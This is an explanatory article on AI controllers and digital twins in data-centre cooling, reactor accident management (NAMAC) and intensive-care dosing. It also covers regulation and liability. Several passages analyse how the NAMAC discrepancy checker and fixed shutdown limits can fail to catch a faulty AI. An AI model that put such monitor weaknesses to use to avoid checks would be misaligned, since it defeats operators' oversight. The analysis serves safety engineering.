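Even the ordinary controller did not always stay within some other limits, so the researchers and Trane relaxed them. This is reasonable for limits that protect comfort. In a reactor, engineers would need evidence that a limit was unnecessarily strict before relaxing it, because the software's inability to meet it would not justify the change.

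Sensors also drifted. In one case, a chiller's own sensor read 2°F higher than the main sensor, which determined whether the water met its 45°F limit. The AI learned to set the chiller to 47°F, which produced 45°F at the main sensor. This saved energy, but the setting was correct only if the main sensor was accurate. If a technician corrected the chiller's sensor, the 47°F setting would produce 47°F water until the model learned the new relationship, which would leave an office building warm for a few hours.

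### A simulated reactor loses a pump

NAMAC (Nearly Autonomous Management and Control) is a research system that recommends actions to reactor operators during an accident. *Development and Assessment of a Nearly Autonomous Management and Control System* (Lin, Athe and colleagues, 2020) tested it on a simulation of Experimental Breeder Reactor II (EBR-II), a research reactor in Idaho that closed in 1994. Two pumps circulated liquid sodium to cool its core. In the simulated accident, one pump slows to half speed over 50 seconds.

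NAMAC divides the work among several digital twins:

1. The diagnosis twin estimates the highest temperature at the centre of the fuel, which no sensor measures, from sodium temperatures at three other places.
2. The strategy inventory lists what the working pump could do.
3. The prediction twin forecasts the fuel temperature for each option.
4. The strategy assessment ranks the options and recommends the best one.

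A discrepancy checker then compares the reactor's behaviour with the forecast. If they differ too much, it calls for a scram, a rapid shutdown in which control rods stop the nuclear chain reaction.

In the main test, NAMAC recommended running the working pump at 150% of its normal speed immediately. The fuel peaked at 655.5°C, below the 685°C limit and slightly below the forecast of 664.1°C. With no action, it reached 698.8°C.

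The test was easier than a real accident. The sensors were perfect, and the simulation paused while NAMAC computed its advice. The same simulator had also produced the 1,024 training runs, all with the same pump fault. If the simulator misrepresented the reactor, NAMAC would have learned the error, and the test would have counted it as correct.

When the pump failed faster than in the training runs, NAMAC sometimes predicted a safe temperature for fuel that went on to exceed the limit. The researchers had left the discrepancy checker out of these tests, and they expected it to catch such cases.

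### Forty-six more pump failures

In *Digital-Twin-Based Improvements to Diagnosis, Prognosis, Strategy Assessment, and Discrepancy Checking*, Lin, Athe and colleagues (2021) rebuilt the twins with networks that use the recent history of each reading. They generated about 12,000 simulated runs and tested the new system on 46 pump failures of different sizes and speeds. Its predictions of fuel temperature and reactor power met the researchers' requirements in 96% of cases on average, while its predictions of each plan's score met them in 67%.

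In three of the most severe failures, where the pump lost all its driving force within about ten seconds, the errors exceeded the 10% threshold at which the checker calls for a scram. The researchers had given the system information that the diagnosis twin would have to work out in a real accident: how far the failing pump would decline and when the decline would stop.

The diagnosis twin could also be very sensitive to noise. When the researchers added random noise of 0.1%, or about 0.4°C, to the sodium temperature above the core, the twin's typical error in fuel temperature rose from about 1.4°C to 13.9°C. A simpler network's error rose only from 1.6°C to 1.8°C, but that network coped worse with pump failures of unfamiliar sizes. Lin and colleagues report that the newer type of network stayed accurate under noise and sensor drift in other tests with four inputs.

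The rule for ranking plans has a weakness too. For each second of a 250-second forecast, it awards 5 points if the fuel is between 600°C and 615°C, 1 point between 615°C and 685°C, and −10 above 685°C. It gives similar points for power and pump effort. Suppose two plans differ only in fuel temperature:

- 200 seconds at 610°C and 50 seconds above the limit: 200 × 5 − 50 × 10 = 500
- 250 seconds at 620°C: 250 × 1 = 250

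The rule gives a higher rank to the plan that breaks the safety limit. The researchers describe the points as synthetic and didn't try to optimise them. The system would need to discard every plan with a forecast above 685°C before ranking the rest.

### What the discrepancy checker can see

The checker compares reactor power and fuel temperature with their forecasts. Sensors measure the power, but the "observed" fuel temperature is the diagnosis twin's estimate, and the prediction twin starts from that same estimate. If a faulty sodium sensor makes the diagnosis twin underestimate the fuel temperature, the forecast may be too low by a similar amount, and the two temperatures will agree.

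The 10% threshold is also loose. The fuel normally runs at about 606°C, so the checker allows an average error of about 60°C. If NAMAC forecast a steady 626°C while the fuel was really at 686°C, the fuel would be over its limit, and the checker would not trigger unless the power reading revealed the problem. The researchers chose 10% only for demonstration.

In the 2021 demonstration, the first check came 90 seconds after the pump began to fail. In the 2020 run without any action, the fuel had already reached 698.8°C after 53.5 seconds. A checker meant to prevent damage would therefore have to run continuously.

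The checker is useful for telling operators when NAMAC's forecasts have become unreliable, but it depends on some of the same sensors and models as the advice it checks, so it isn't an independent safety system. Wang, Lin and Dinh (2024) have since proposed a way to assess NAMAC's twins together, including how they affect each other, because assessing each twin separately can miss errors that pass between them.

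### Which nuclear twins use real equipment

NAMAC's published tests are simulations, but other projects have connected digital twins to hardware. Power Magazine describes a twin that receives live data from AGN-201, a small research reactor. Idaho National Laboratory, which worked on the project, calls it the first of its kind in the industry. Nuclear Engineering International reports that the laboratory has also tested a twin on a rig that imitates a microreactor but uses no nuclear fuel.

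Researchers at Argonne National Laboratory have built digital twins of EBR-II and of a generic reactor cooled by molten salt. The laboratory's *Virtual models paving the way for advanced nuclear reactors* presents them as tools for monitoring and predicting a reactor's behaviour.

*GURU* (2026) proposes a digital twin for a microreactor that a helicopter could carry. Tam Fortis Solutions is developing a reactor of this class, but the test case is an open reference design assembled from published national-laboratory designs and the company's public figures. Under human supervision, learned models would quickly rank the possible actions, and validated physics models would confirm the choice. This check could catch errors like those of the insulin networks if the physics models are accurate and fast enough.

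None of these projects has put machine-learning software in control of a working power reactor. When someone asked the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) whether AI might withdraw control rods automatically as the fuel is used up, the agency replied that it was preparing for "potential future applications".

### What nuclear regulators ask for

Nuclear regulators expect defence in depth, which means several layers of protection, each able to limit an accident if the previous one fails. The main US design criteria for power reactors require a protection system that still works if the ordinary control system fails or if any one of its own components fails.

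A common design uses four separate sets of sensors and electronics, and shuts the reactor down if any two detect danger. The other three sets can still trigger a shutdown if one fails to respond, and a false alarm from a single set doesn't stop the reactor. Because identical software has the same bugs, the NRC also asks designers to analyse failures that could affect several sets at once. Designers often add a backup that uses different technology.

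NRC's AI strategy for 2023 to 2027 includes a rough scale of autonomy.

| Level | Who makes the decision | Closest example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | People, without AI | A conventional plant |
| 1 | People, with AI that doesn't affect safety or control | Software that schedules office work |
| 2 | People, who check and carry out the AI's recommendations | NAMAC; Google's 2016 system |
| 3 | The AI, supervised by people | Google's 2018 system; the two buildings |
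| 4 | The AI, without human intervention | None of these systems |

Autonomy alone is a poor guide to risk. Google's cooling system is more autonomous than NAMAC, but wrong advice from NAMAC during a reactor accident could do much more harm than a wrong chiller setting.

Nuclear Engineering International's *UK regulators issue nuclear AI guidelines* reports that a joint paper by the American, British and Canadian nuclear regulators covers how to manage AI according to its autonomy and the consequences of its failure. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *New paper's international considerations for AI in the nuclear sector* (2024) calls it the first such collaboration on AI between nuclear regulators. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC (2024) state in the paper that it contains neither requirements nor guidance, so a reactor developer can't treat it as a checklist for approval.

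Software that keeps learning will be especially hard to fit into this system. In World Nuclear News' *Guidelines drawn up for AI use in nuclear sector*, the regulators say that retraining could help AI improve quickly. But their paper also calls AI's rapid pace "somewhat antithetical" to the industry's slow process for making changes, according to MeriTalk. In September 2024, the NRC held a workshop on how its existing rules apply to AI. One purpose of the workshop series was to prepare for safety reviews of future applications, according to the NRC's *Summary of the September 17, 2024, Public Workshop on Artificial Intelligence*.

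US rules written for large plants have required a licensed operator at the controls whenever the reactor is running. A remotely operated microreactor with nobody on site would need an exemption or different rules, even if its controller contained no AI.

### What a separate shutdown system changes

Suppose a reactor's designers must show that a dangerous accident will happen less than once in 10,000 years. If the AI is the only protection, its dangerous mistakes must be that rare too. T years of operation without such a mistake would show, with 95% confidence, only that the rate is below about 3/T a year, so the designers would need about 30,000 years of operation without one.

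Now suppose a separate system shuts the reactor down whenever a measurement crosses a fixed limit, and fails one time in 10,000. If the AI pushes the reactor to that limit once a year, the accident rate is

1 per year × 1/10,000 = once in 10,000 years.

The designers now have to show only that the AI needs the shutdown system no more than once a year, which takes about three years of operation without needing it. They also have to prove that the shutdown system is reliable, but this is more manageable because it does one simple thing and engineers can test it repeatedly without waiting for an accident.

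The AI's quality still matters, because the accident rate would be 52 times higher if the shutdown system had to step in once a week instead of once a year. Retraining also complicates the evidence, since a model retrained every day, like the one in the two buildings, would go through about 1,100 versions in three years. The shutdown system limits the harm a bad version can do, as long as the system's limits stay fixed and the AI can't change them.

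### Where separate protection fails

This calculation assumes that the AI and the shutdown system fail for unrelated reasons. Suppose that in 1% of the cases where the AI makes a dangerous mistake, the cause is a faulty sensor that the shutdown system also uses. The accident rate then becomes

1 per year × (1/100 + 1/10,000) ≈ once in 99 years.

This is about 100 times worse, and improving the rest of the shutdown system would barely help. The protection system needs its own sensors, preferably of a different type. A cyberattack that reached both systems would have the same effect as a shared sensor, so the AI's network shouldn't be able to send commands to the protection system.

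Shutdown limits also don't prevent damage that builds up slowly. A limit of 685°C does nothing about fuel that spends months at 680°C. Similarly, an AI that often solves problems by overdriving a pump may never cross a limit, but Lin and colleagues note that running a pump far from its best operating point can wear it out early. The plant could then be without a pump it needs in an accident. Engineers have to track such damage over time with inspections and set limits on total use.

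Shutting down can itself be dangerous. A data centre can't stop its cooling while the servers are running, so its safe option is to return to conventional control. A reactor can stop its chain reaction within seconds, but the fuel keeps producing heat, at first about 6% of full power, or nearly 4 MW for a reactor of EBR-II's size. At Fukushima in 2011, the running reactors shut down as intended after the earthquake, but the tsunami then cut the power to their cooling systems, and three cores melted.

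Better physical design can reduce this danger. In 1986, engineers at EBR-II turned off the main pumps at full power and prevented the automatic shutdown. As the core heated up, its materials expanded, which slowed the chain reaction, and the sodium coolant kept circulating naturally. The reactor cooled down without damage and without needing software.

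## Who answers for the decision under European and American law

A patient's body can't withstand a bad command the way EBR-II's core did, so automatic treatment will sometimes harm people, and someone will have to answer for that harm. Ibrahim Habli, Tom Lawton and Zoe Porter argue in *Artificial intelligence in health care* that hospitals and patients may hold clinicians accountable for decisions the clinicians neither control nor understand.

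In a hypothetical case, a digital twin runs the pump that gives an intensive care patient a blood-pressure drug. Every five minutes the software sets a new dose and shows it on a screen, where a doctor can cancel it. One night the patient starts to bleed internally. The twin wrongly attributes the falling pressure to widened blood vessels and keeps raising the dose, which cuts off the blood supply to part of the bowel.

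The maker had tested the twin on very few bleeding patients. Its instructions call for one doctor for every four patients, but the hospital had given this doctor ten. A blood test result that pointed to bleeding had been on the doctor's screen for 40 minutes.

### Control and knowledge

Many philosophers hold that a person is morally responsible for an action only if they had control over it and understood it and its likely consequences well enough. A person who lost control through their own recklessness, or whose ignorance was negligent, can still be responsible.

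The doctor in the example meets neither condition very well. With ten patients who each get a new dose every five minutes, the doctor faces 120 decisions an hour, or one every 30 seconds. Even with four patients, the doctor would have 75 seconds per decision. The doctor also can't see why the twin inferred widened vessels.

Habli and colleagues wrote about software that only gives advice, such as the AI Clinician. The doctor controls the final choice, but the software has already interpreted the data and may lack information the doctor can see. For example, no electronic record captures the fluid a patient loses through sweat and breath, so software that tries to allow for this loss may recommend more fluid for a patient who is visibly waterlogged. A doctor might also ignore a strange blood result as a probable laboratory error, while the software treats it as accurate.

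Doctors who work out their own answer each time gain little from the software, and doctors who accept its answer unexamined have even less control and knowledge than before. Habli and colleagues want developers and safety engineers included when people judge who is responsible for harm, but conclude that none of these people fully meets the two conditions either. Their analysis does not cover legal liability.

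The argument is convincing about the doctor at the bedside, but the maker and the hospital may still be to blame. The maker decided how many bleeding patients to include in its tests, and the hospital decided how many patients to give one doctor. Both had months to think about these choices and could have foreseen the danger. If their ignorance was negligent, the second condition doesn't excuse them.

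Doctors also prescribe drugs without knowing exactly how they work. They rely on trials that show what a drug does, and a doctor could rely on a well-tested twin in the same way. This argument doesn't yet apply well to sepsis, since no patient in the studies described earlier received the doses that software recommended.

### Who should carry the cost?

One answer is to share responsibility among everyone who shaped the decision. This fits the facts of the example, but it can leave the patient with a dozen people who each contributed only a little. Someone would also have to find out what each of them did, which may be hard when the relevant choices are hidden in a training dataset.

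Strict liability avoids much of that inquiry. The maker, careless or not, pays for harm caused by a defective product and spreads the cost over its customers. If the product causes one injury costing €1 million for every 10,000 patients treated, the price has to rise by €100 per patient. The maker is also the party best able to correct the software. But strict liability still applies only if the product was defective, and a patient can be paid without learning why the injury happened.

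Hospitals can also have their own duties, such as providing enough staff, training them and withdrawing equipment that behaves oddly. These duties are easier to enforce than a duty to understand the software, because a court can check a staff rota. They don't help if the hospital followed every instruction and the twin was still wrong.

The replies work best together because each covers a different failure. Some countries go further for medical injuries in general. Sweden's patient insurance scheme, for example, compensates many avoidable injuries without anyone having to prove fault.

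### Which European rules apply, and when

Several European laws would bear on the example, and some of them don't apply yet.

| Rule | Status |
|---|---|
| Medical Device Regulation | In force |
| AI Act duties for high-risk systems in areas such as critical infrastructure | Delayed to 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act duties for high-risk systems in medical devices | Delayed to 2 August 2028 |
| Removing medical devices from most of the AI Act | Proposed |
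| GDPR rule on solely automated decisions | In force, with amendments proposed |
| New Product Liability Directive | Covers products marketed from 9 December 2026, but most countries were late in preparing national laws |

The Medical Device Regulation already places heavy duties on the maker. It puts closed-loop devices that largely determine a patient's treatment in class III, the highest-risk class. A notified body, which is an outside organisation, must assess such a device before sale. The maker must have clinical evidence, limit the harm from any single fault, keep monitoring the device in use, and have enough money or insurance to cover its potential liability.

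Before the controller reached any hospital, a notified body could therefore have asked how the twin behaved in bleeding patients. The controller is still regulated despite the delay to the AI Act.

### What the AI Act asks of the maker and the hospital

The EU's 2024 AI Act treats a medical AI system as high-risk if it is a device, or a safety component of one, that needs assessment by a notified body, so the controller counts as high-risk.

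Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the maker to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. The supervisor must be able to understand the system's limits, notice abnormal behavior, stay aware of the tendency to trust its output too much (automation bias), override that output, and stop the system in a safe state. The oversight required depends on the system's risk and autonomy, so Article 14 doesn't require a doctor to approve every dose.

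A cancel button is hardly effective oversight, though, when the system makes a new decision every 30 seconds. Doctors in the Imperial simulation let some unsafe doses through even when a researcher asked them about each one. The maker could make supervision easier, for example by adding an alarm that sounds when three increases in a row fail to raise the pressure as predicted. It would also need to provide a fallback for when the doctor presses stop.

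Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The maker must state the system's accuracy in the instructions, make the system resilient to faults, for instance with a backup, and protect the data and the model against tampering. If the system keeps learning in use, the maker must also deal with feedback loops. The article sets no minimum accuracy. The glucose networks showed that a model can forecast well and still be wrong about treatment, so a maker could declare an excellent forecasting figure for such a model.

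Under Article 26, the hospital must follow the instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, authority and support, and suspend the system if it becomes dangerous. A hospital that gave one doctor ten patients instead of four would probably violate the article.

### Why the duties were postponed

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed the dates, which had been August 2026 and August 2027. The technical standards that companies need in order to comply were late, and so were the national authorities that enforce the Act. The new regulation has been in force since 27 July 2026.

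The earlier of the two new dates applies to software that helps keep infrastructure, such as an electricity supply, safe. Software that only optimises performance doesn't count as a safety component unless its failure would endanger people or property. Google's cooling software might therefore fall outside the high-risk rules.

Older models also get a lasting exemption. If a maker sells the first unit of a controller in July 2028, it can keep selling that model after August 2028 without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. This avoids recalling devices that work well, but it gives makers a reason not to update ageing models that need it.

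Some of the AI Act's duties may never apply in full to medical devices. By August 2027 the European Commission has to specify where existing product laws already give equal protection, and it can then limit Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 for those products. Those articles include the maker's duties on oversight and accuracy, but the hospital's duties under Article 26 would remain.

### The proposed reform of medical-device law

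A separate Commission bill of 16 December 2025, listed by the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026), would go further. It would simplify the Medical Device Regulation and move medical devices to the part of the AI Act's list of product laws where almost none of the Act applies directly. The Commission could then write AI requirements into device law instead.

National governments had not yet agreed a position by June 2026, according to the Council of the European Union's progress report, *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026). Several supported a single set of rules for AI devices, while some wanted to add to the Commission's proposed powers to set AI-specific requirements.

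Parliament's health committee adopted its own position on 3 December 2026, according to the Romanian news article *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*, published by Calea Europeană. The committee wants to remove duplicate requirements, let some updates go ahead without a full new assessment, and have the Commission write rules tailored to AI devices. The full Parliament was aiming to vote in early 2027 and would then have to agree a text with the governments.

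Moving medical devices out of most of the AI Act would also remove the hospital's duties under Article 26, which the Commission can't remove with its existing power. The committee seems to have noticed this, since it wants healthcare institutions to have rules on documentation and human oversight for high-risk devices. Without such rules, the reform could leave the maker with detailed duties and the hospital with none, even though the hospital decides how many patients a doctor supervises.

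### Does a nominal supervisor make the decision human?

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent.

The leading judgment concerns credit scoring. SCHUFA, a German company, calculated scores that predicted whether people would repay loans, and a bank refused a woman a loan after receiving a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and the bank made the decision. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the bank could blame a score it couldn't explain, and the rule wouldn't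 apply to SCHUFA, which could explain it.

Under the reasoning in the SCHUFA judgment, a doctor's signature on each dose might not be enough to make the decision human if the hospital's doctors approve nearly everything a twin recommends. The controller's decisions in the example can be called automated without stretching the judgment, because each dose goes ahead unless someone intervenes.

If Article 22 applies, the GDPR allows decisions based on health data only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest, with safeguards in both cases. An insulin-pump user can consent before the pump is switched on, but a patient who arrives unconscious with septic shock can't. The GDPR's usual emergency ground for handling health data doesn't cover these decisions, so the hospital would need a specific law. Patients also couldn't use their right to contest a decision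 before a drug that works within a minute or two took effect.

No leading judgment settles whether a dose of medicine counts as a "decision" in this sense. A court might see the controller as a treatment that doctors chose, and its individual doses as part of that treatment. That reading would be more practical for intensive care, but it would give patients less protection where the software has the most authority.

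The Commission has proposed changes to the GDPR, including a rewrite of Article 22. These changes were still under negotiation after the AI Act amendments took effect, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

### Suing the maker in Europe

The AI Act lets authorities fine companies, but it doesn't compensate patients. To get compensation, the patient would rely mainly on product liability law. The old European rules date from 1985, and lawyers have long disputed whether they cover software by itself.

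The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive 2024/2853* (2024), treats software as a product. A patient has to prove that a defect caused damage, but not that the maker was careless. Covered damage includes psychological harm, according to LexBlog's *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (2025). The maker can't exclude its liability by contract, and a failure to supply security updates can be a defect, according to the law firm Reed Smith.

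The controller is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court must also consider how any ability to keep learning after sale affects the controller. The maker would argue that its instructions told a doctor to supervise. The patient could answer that a maker should expect supervisors to miss things, and that even with four patients a doctor couldn't have reviewed every dose.

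Choosing what to compare the twin with is harder. Suppose 20 of every 100 patients die with ordinary treatment and 18 die with the twin, but some of those 18 would have survived under a doctor. The twin lowers the death rate but also causes some deaths. The Directive doesn't state whether a court should compare the twin with a good doctor, the previous device or the best software available. An ordinary bleeding patient is a foreseeable case, so the maker in the example would have trouble under any of these standards.

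The patient can prove a claim more easily than under the old rules. A court can order the maker to disclose evidence and, if necessary, to present it in a form that is easy to understand. For this injury, the maker might have to compile the twin's estimates from that night into something a judge could follow. The court presumes a defect if the maker fails to disclose the evidence, or if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, the patient may need to show only that a defect or causal link is likely.

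The maker has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. This defence would be weak for a twin that gives misleading estimates of treatment effects, because researchers have published ways to test for them. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Finland will continue to exclude the defence altogether and Germany will keep it in most cases.

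A hospital can also legally become a manufacturer if it substantially modifies the software outside the maker's control, for example by retraining the model on its own patients' data. It may then take on the same strict liability. Hospitals that want to adapt a model to local patients should first agree with the maker on who controls the change.

### From 9 December, but not everywhere

The Directive covers products marketed from 9 December 2026. The published text originally said "after 9 December 2026", but the EU has since corrected this to after 8 December (Baird, 2026). A controller sold in November 2026 remains under the old rules even if it injures someone in 2030.

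Each EU country also has to write the Directive into its own law. With fewer than four months left to do so, Reed Smith counted only three that had finished: Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania. Twelve had draft laws, seven had taken first steps, and five, including Spain and Greece, had shown no public progress. Several of the twelve expected to finish in the autumn, so the count may have changed.

A missed deadline matters because a patient generally can't use a directive directly against a private company. Judges must still read existing national law in line with the Directive as far as they can, and the patient may be able to sue the state for the delay, but neither option is as good as a clear claim against the maker.

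National law still governs claims against the doctor or hospital, and liability usually depends on whether they were at fault. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a directive to make fault easier to prove when AI was involved, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025.

### When American decision support escapes FDA

In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) describes the resulting division into "device" and "non-device" software. FDA gives its current interpretation of the exemption in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which is final but not binding.

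Software must meet four criteria to be exempt. Under the guidance, for example, a program that reads a hospital patient's daily blood tests and lists several options for intravenous fluids can qualify.

| Criterion | Daily list of fluid options | Blood-pressure controller |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't analyse medical images, signals or patterns | Meets it | Fails, because it reads a continuous pressure signal |
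| Works with ordinary medical information, such as single test results | Meets it | Fails for the same reason |
| Supports a clinician's judgement without directing it | Meets it | Fails, because it sets a specific dose |
| Lets the clinician review the basis for the advice | Must still show this | Fails, because the dose is urgent and nobody reviews it first |

Under the last criterion, software is exempt only if it gives the clinician enough information about its data, methods and limits to reach an independent judgement. FDA considers this impossible for urgent decisions, because the clinician lacks time and automation bias gets worse under pressure. If a company connected the exempt fluid program directly to a pump, no clinician would review its advice, and the program would lose its exemption.

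The blood-pressure controller would have been a device even if a doctor had approved every dose, because it reads continuous signals and the decisions are urgent. The FDA also counts sepsis alerts as devices, and insulin calculators for patients, because patients aren't healthcare professionals.

FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. One example in the guidance is a program that recommends a specific antibiotic for a doctor to consider.

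The exemption's weakness is that it depends on what the maker intends. A program that gives doctors everything they need for a proper review can stay exempt even in a hospital where they approve its advice without reading it. The test in the SCHUFA judgment is how heavily people rely on the output in practice, which is harder for a maker to control but closer to the real risk.

### Malpractice: the doctor and the hospital

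American malpractice law comes mainly from the states. A patient generally must prove that a doctor failed to act as a reasonably careful specialist would have, and that this failure caused the injury. A doctor who uses software still owes the patient that level of care.

The patient in the example would point to the blood test on the screen. The doctor would answer that nobody could watch ten patients and 120 dose changes an hour. Expert witnesses would argue over what a reasonable specialist would have noticed, and either side could win. There is apparently no leading American case about a doctor who followed, or failed to stop, an AI system's choice of treatment.

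As such software becomes more common, patients may sue doctors both for following a bad recommendation and for rejecting a good one. Doctors who write down why they disagreed with the software would be in a better position, though they may not have time to do so.

A hospital is usually liable for the negligence of doctors it employs, but many American hospital doctors are independent contractors. Hospitals also have duties of their own. In *Darling v. Charleston Community Memorial Hospital* (1965), the Illinois Supreme Court upheld a verdict against a hospital after poor care of a broken leg led to amputation. In *Thompson v. Nason Hospital* (1991), Pennsylvania's highest court held that a hospital's duties include providing safe equipment and adequate rules. A rota that ignored the manufacturer's instructions would be strong evidence against the hospital here.

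### Suing the maker in the United States

Courts have held makers liable for medical software that was part of a physical device. In 2009 the Washington Court of Appeals upheld a verdict, including punitive damages, against Edwards Lifesciences after a software fault in a heart monitor made a catheter overheat and burn a patient's heart.

Courts are less consistent about standalone software. In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), a federal appeals court held that an algorithm for deciding whom to release before trial wasn't a product under New Jersey law. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over a chatbot app's design to proceed, but the parties settled before a higher court could rule. The twin in the example controls a pump, so it is more like the heart monitor.

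The maker might argue that, under the learned intermediary doctrine, it only had to warn the doctor. The doctrine assumes that the doctor weighs the warning and then chooses the treatment, so it fits badly when the software chooses the dose and the doctor has 30 seconds to object.

How FDA authorised the device may matter more than any of this. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that premarket approval, FDA's most demanding review, blocks most state-law claims that a device should have had a different design or warning. A patient can still sue if the maker broke FDA's requirements. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the court had allowed claims over a device that FDA cleared through a quicker route for devices that resemble older ones.

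American patients can therefore have the weakest claims over the riskiest devices. The argument for this rule is that a jury sees only the injured patient, while FDA also weighs the patients a device helps. But FDA can only judge the evidence it receives, and if that evidence included few bleeding patients, approval is a poor reason to deny this patient compensation. Under European law, a certificate doesn't block the patient's claim, and breaking a safety rule makes the claim easier to prove.

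### Who pays for the bowel injury?

Suppose the injury costs 1 million euros or dollars, and a court assigns 60% of the responsibility to the maker, 30% to the hospital and 10% to the doctor.

| Where the case arises | What the patient could recover |
|---|---|
| EU country that has adopted the Directive | The full million from the maker, if the controller was defective |
| EU country that missed the deadline | Compensation under the old product rules, or from the hospital if it was at fault |
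| US, device cleared by the quicker route | Compensation from all three |
| US, device with premarket approval | Usually nothing from the maker, and between $400,000 and the full million from the hospital and doctor |

In the first case, the hospital's mistake doesn't reduce what the maker owes the patient, although the maker may be able to recover part of what it paid from the hospital afterwards. In the last case, how much the patient can collect depends on the state. Some states let a patient collect the full amount from any one defendant, while others limit each defendant to its own share and may still assign a share of fault to a maker that the patient can't sue. Some states also cap malpractice damages.

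All of these claims depend on a record of what the twin estimated and predicted that night. Once the AI Act's duties apply, a hospital has to keep the system's logs for at least six months. The Directive gives a patient three years to sue. Unless medical-records law requires longer storage, a hospital could delete the best evidence about the dose two and a half years before the patient's deadline to sue.
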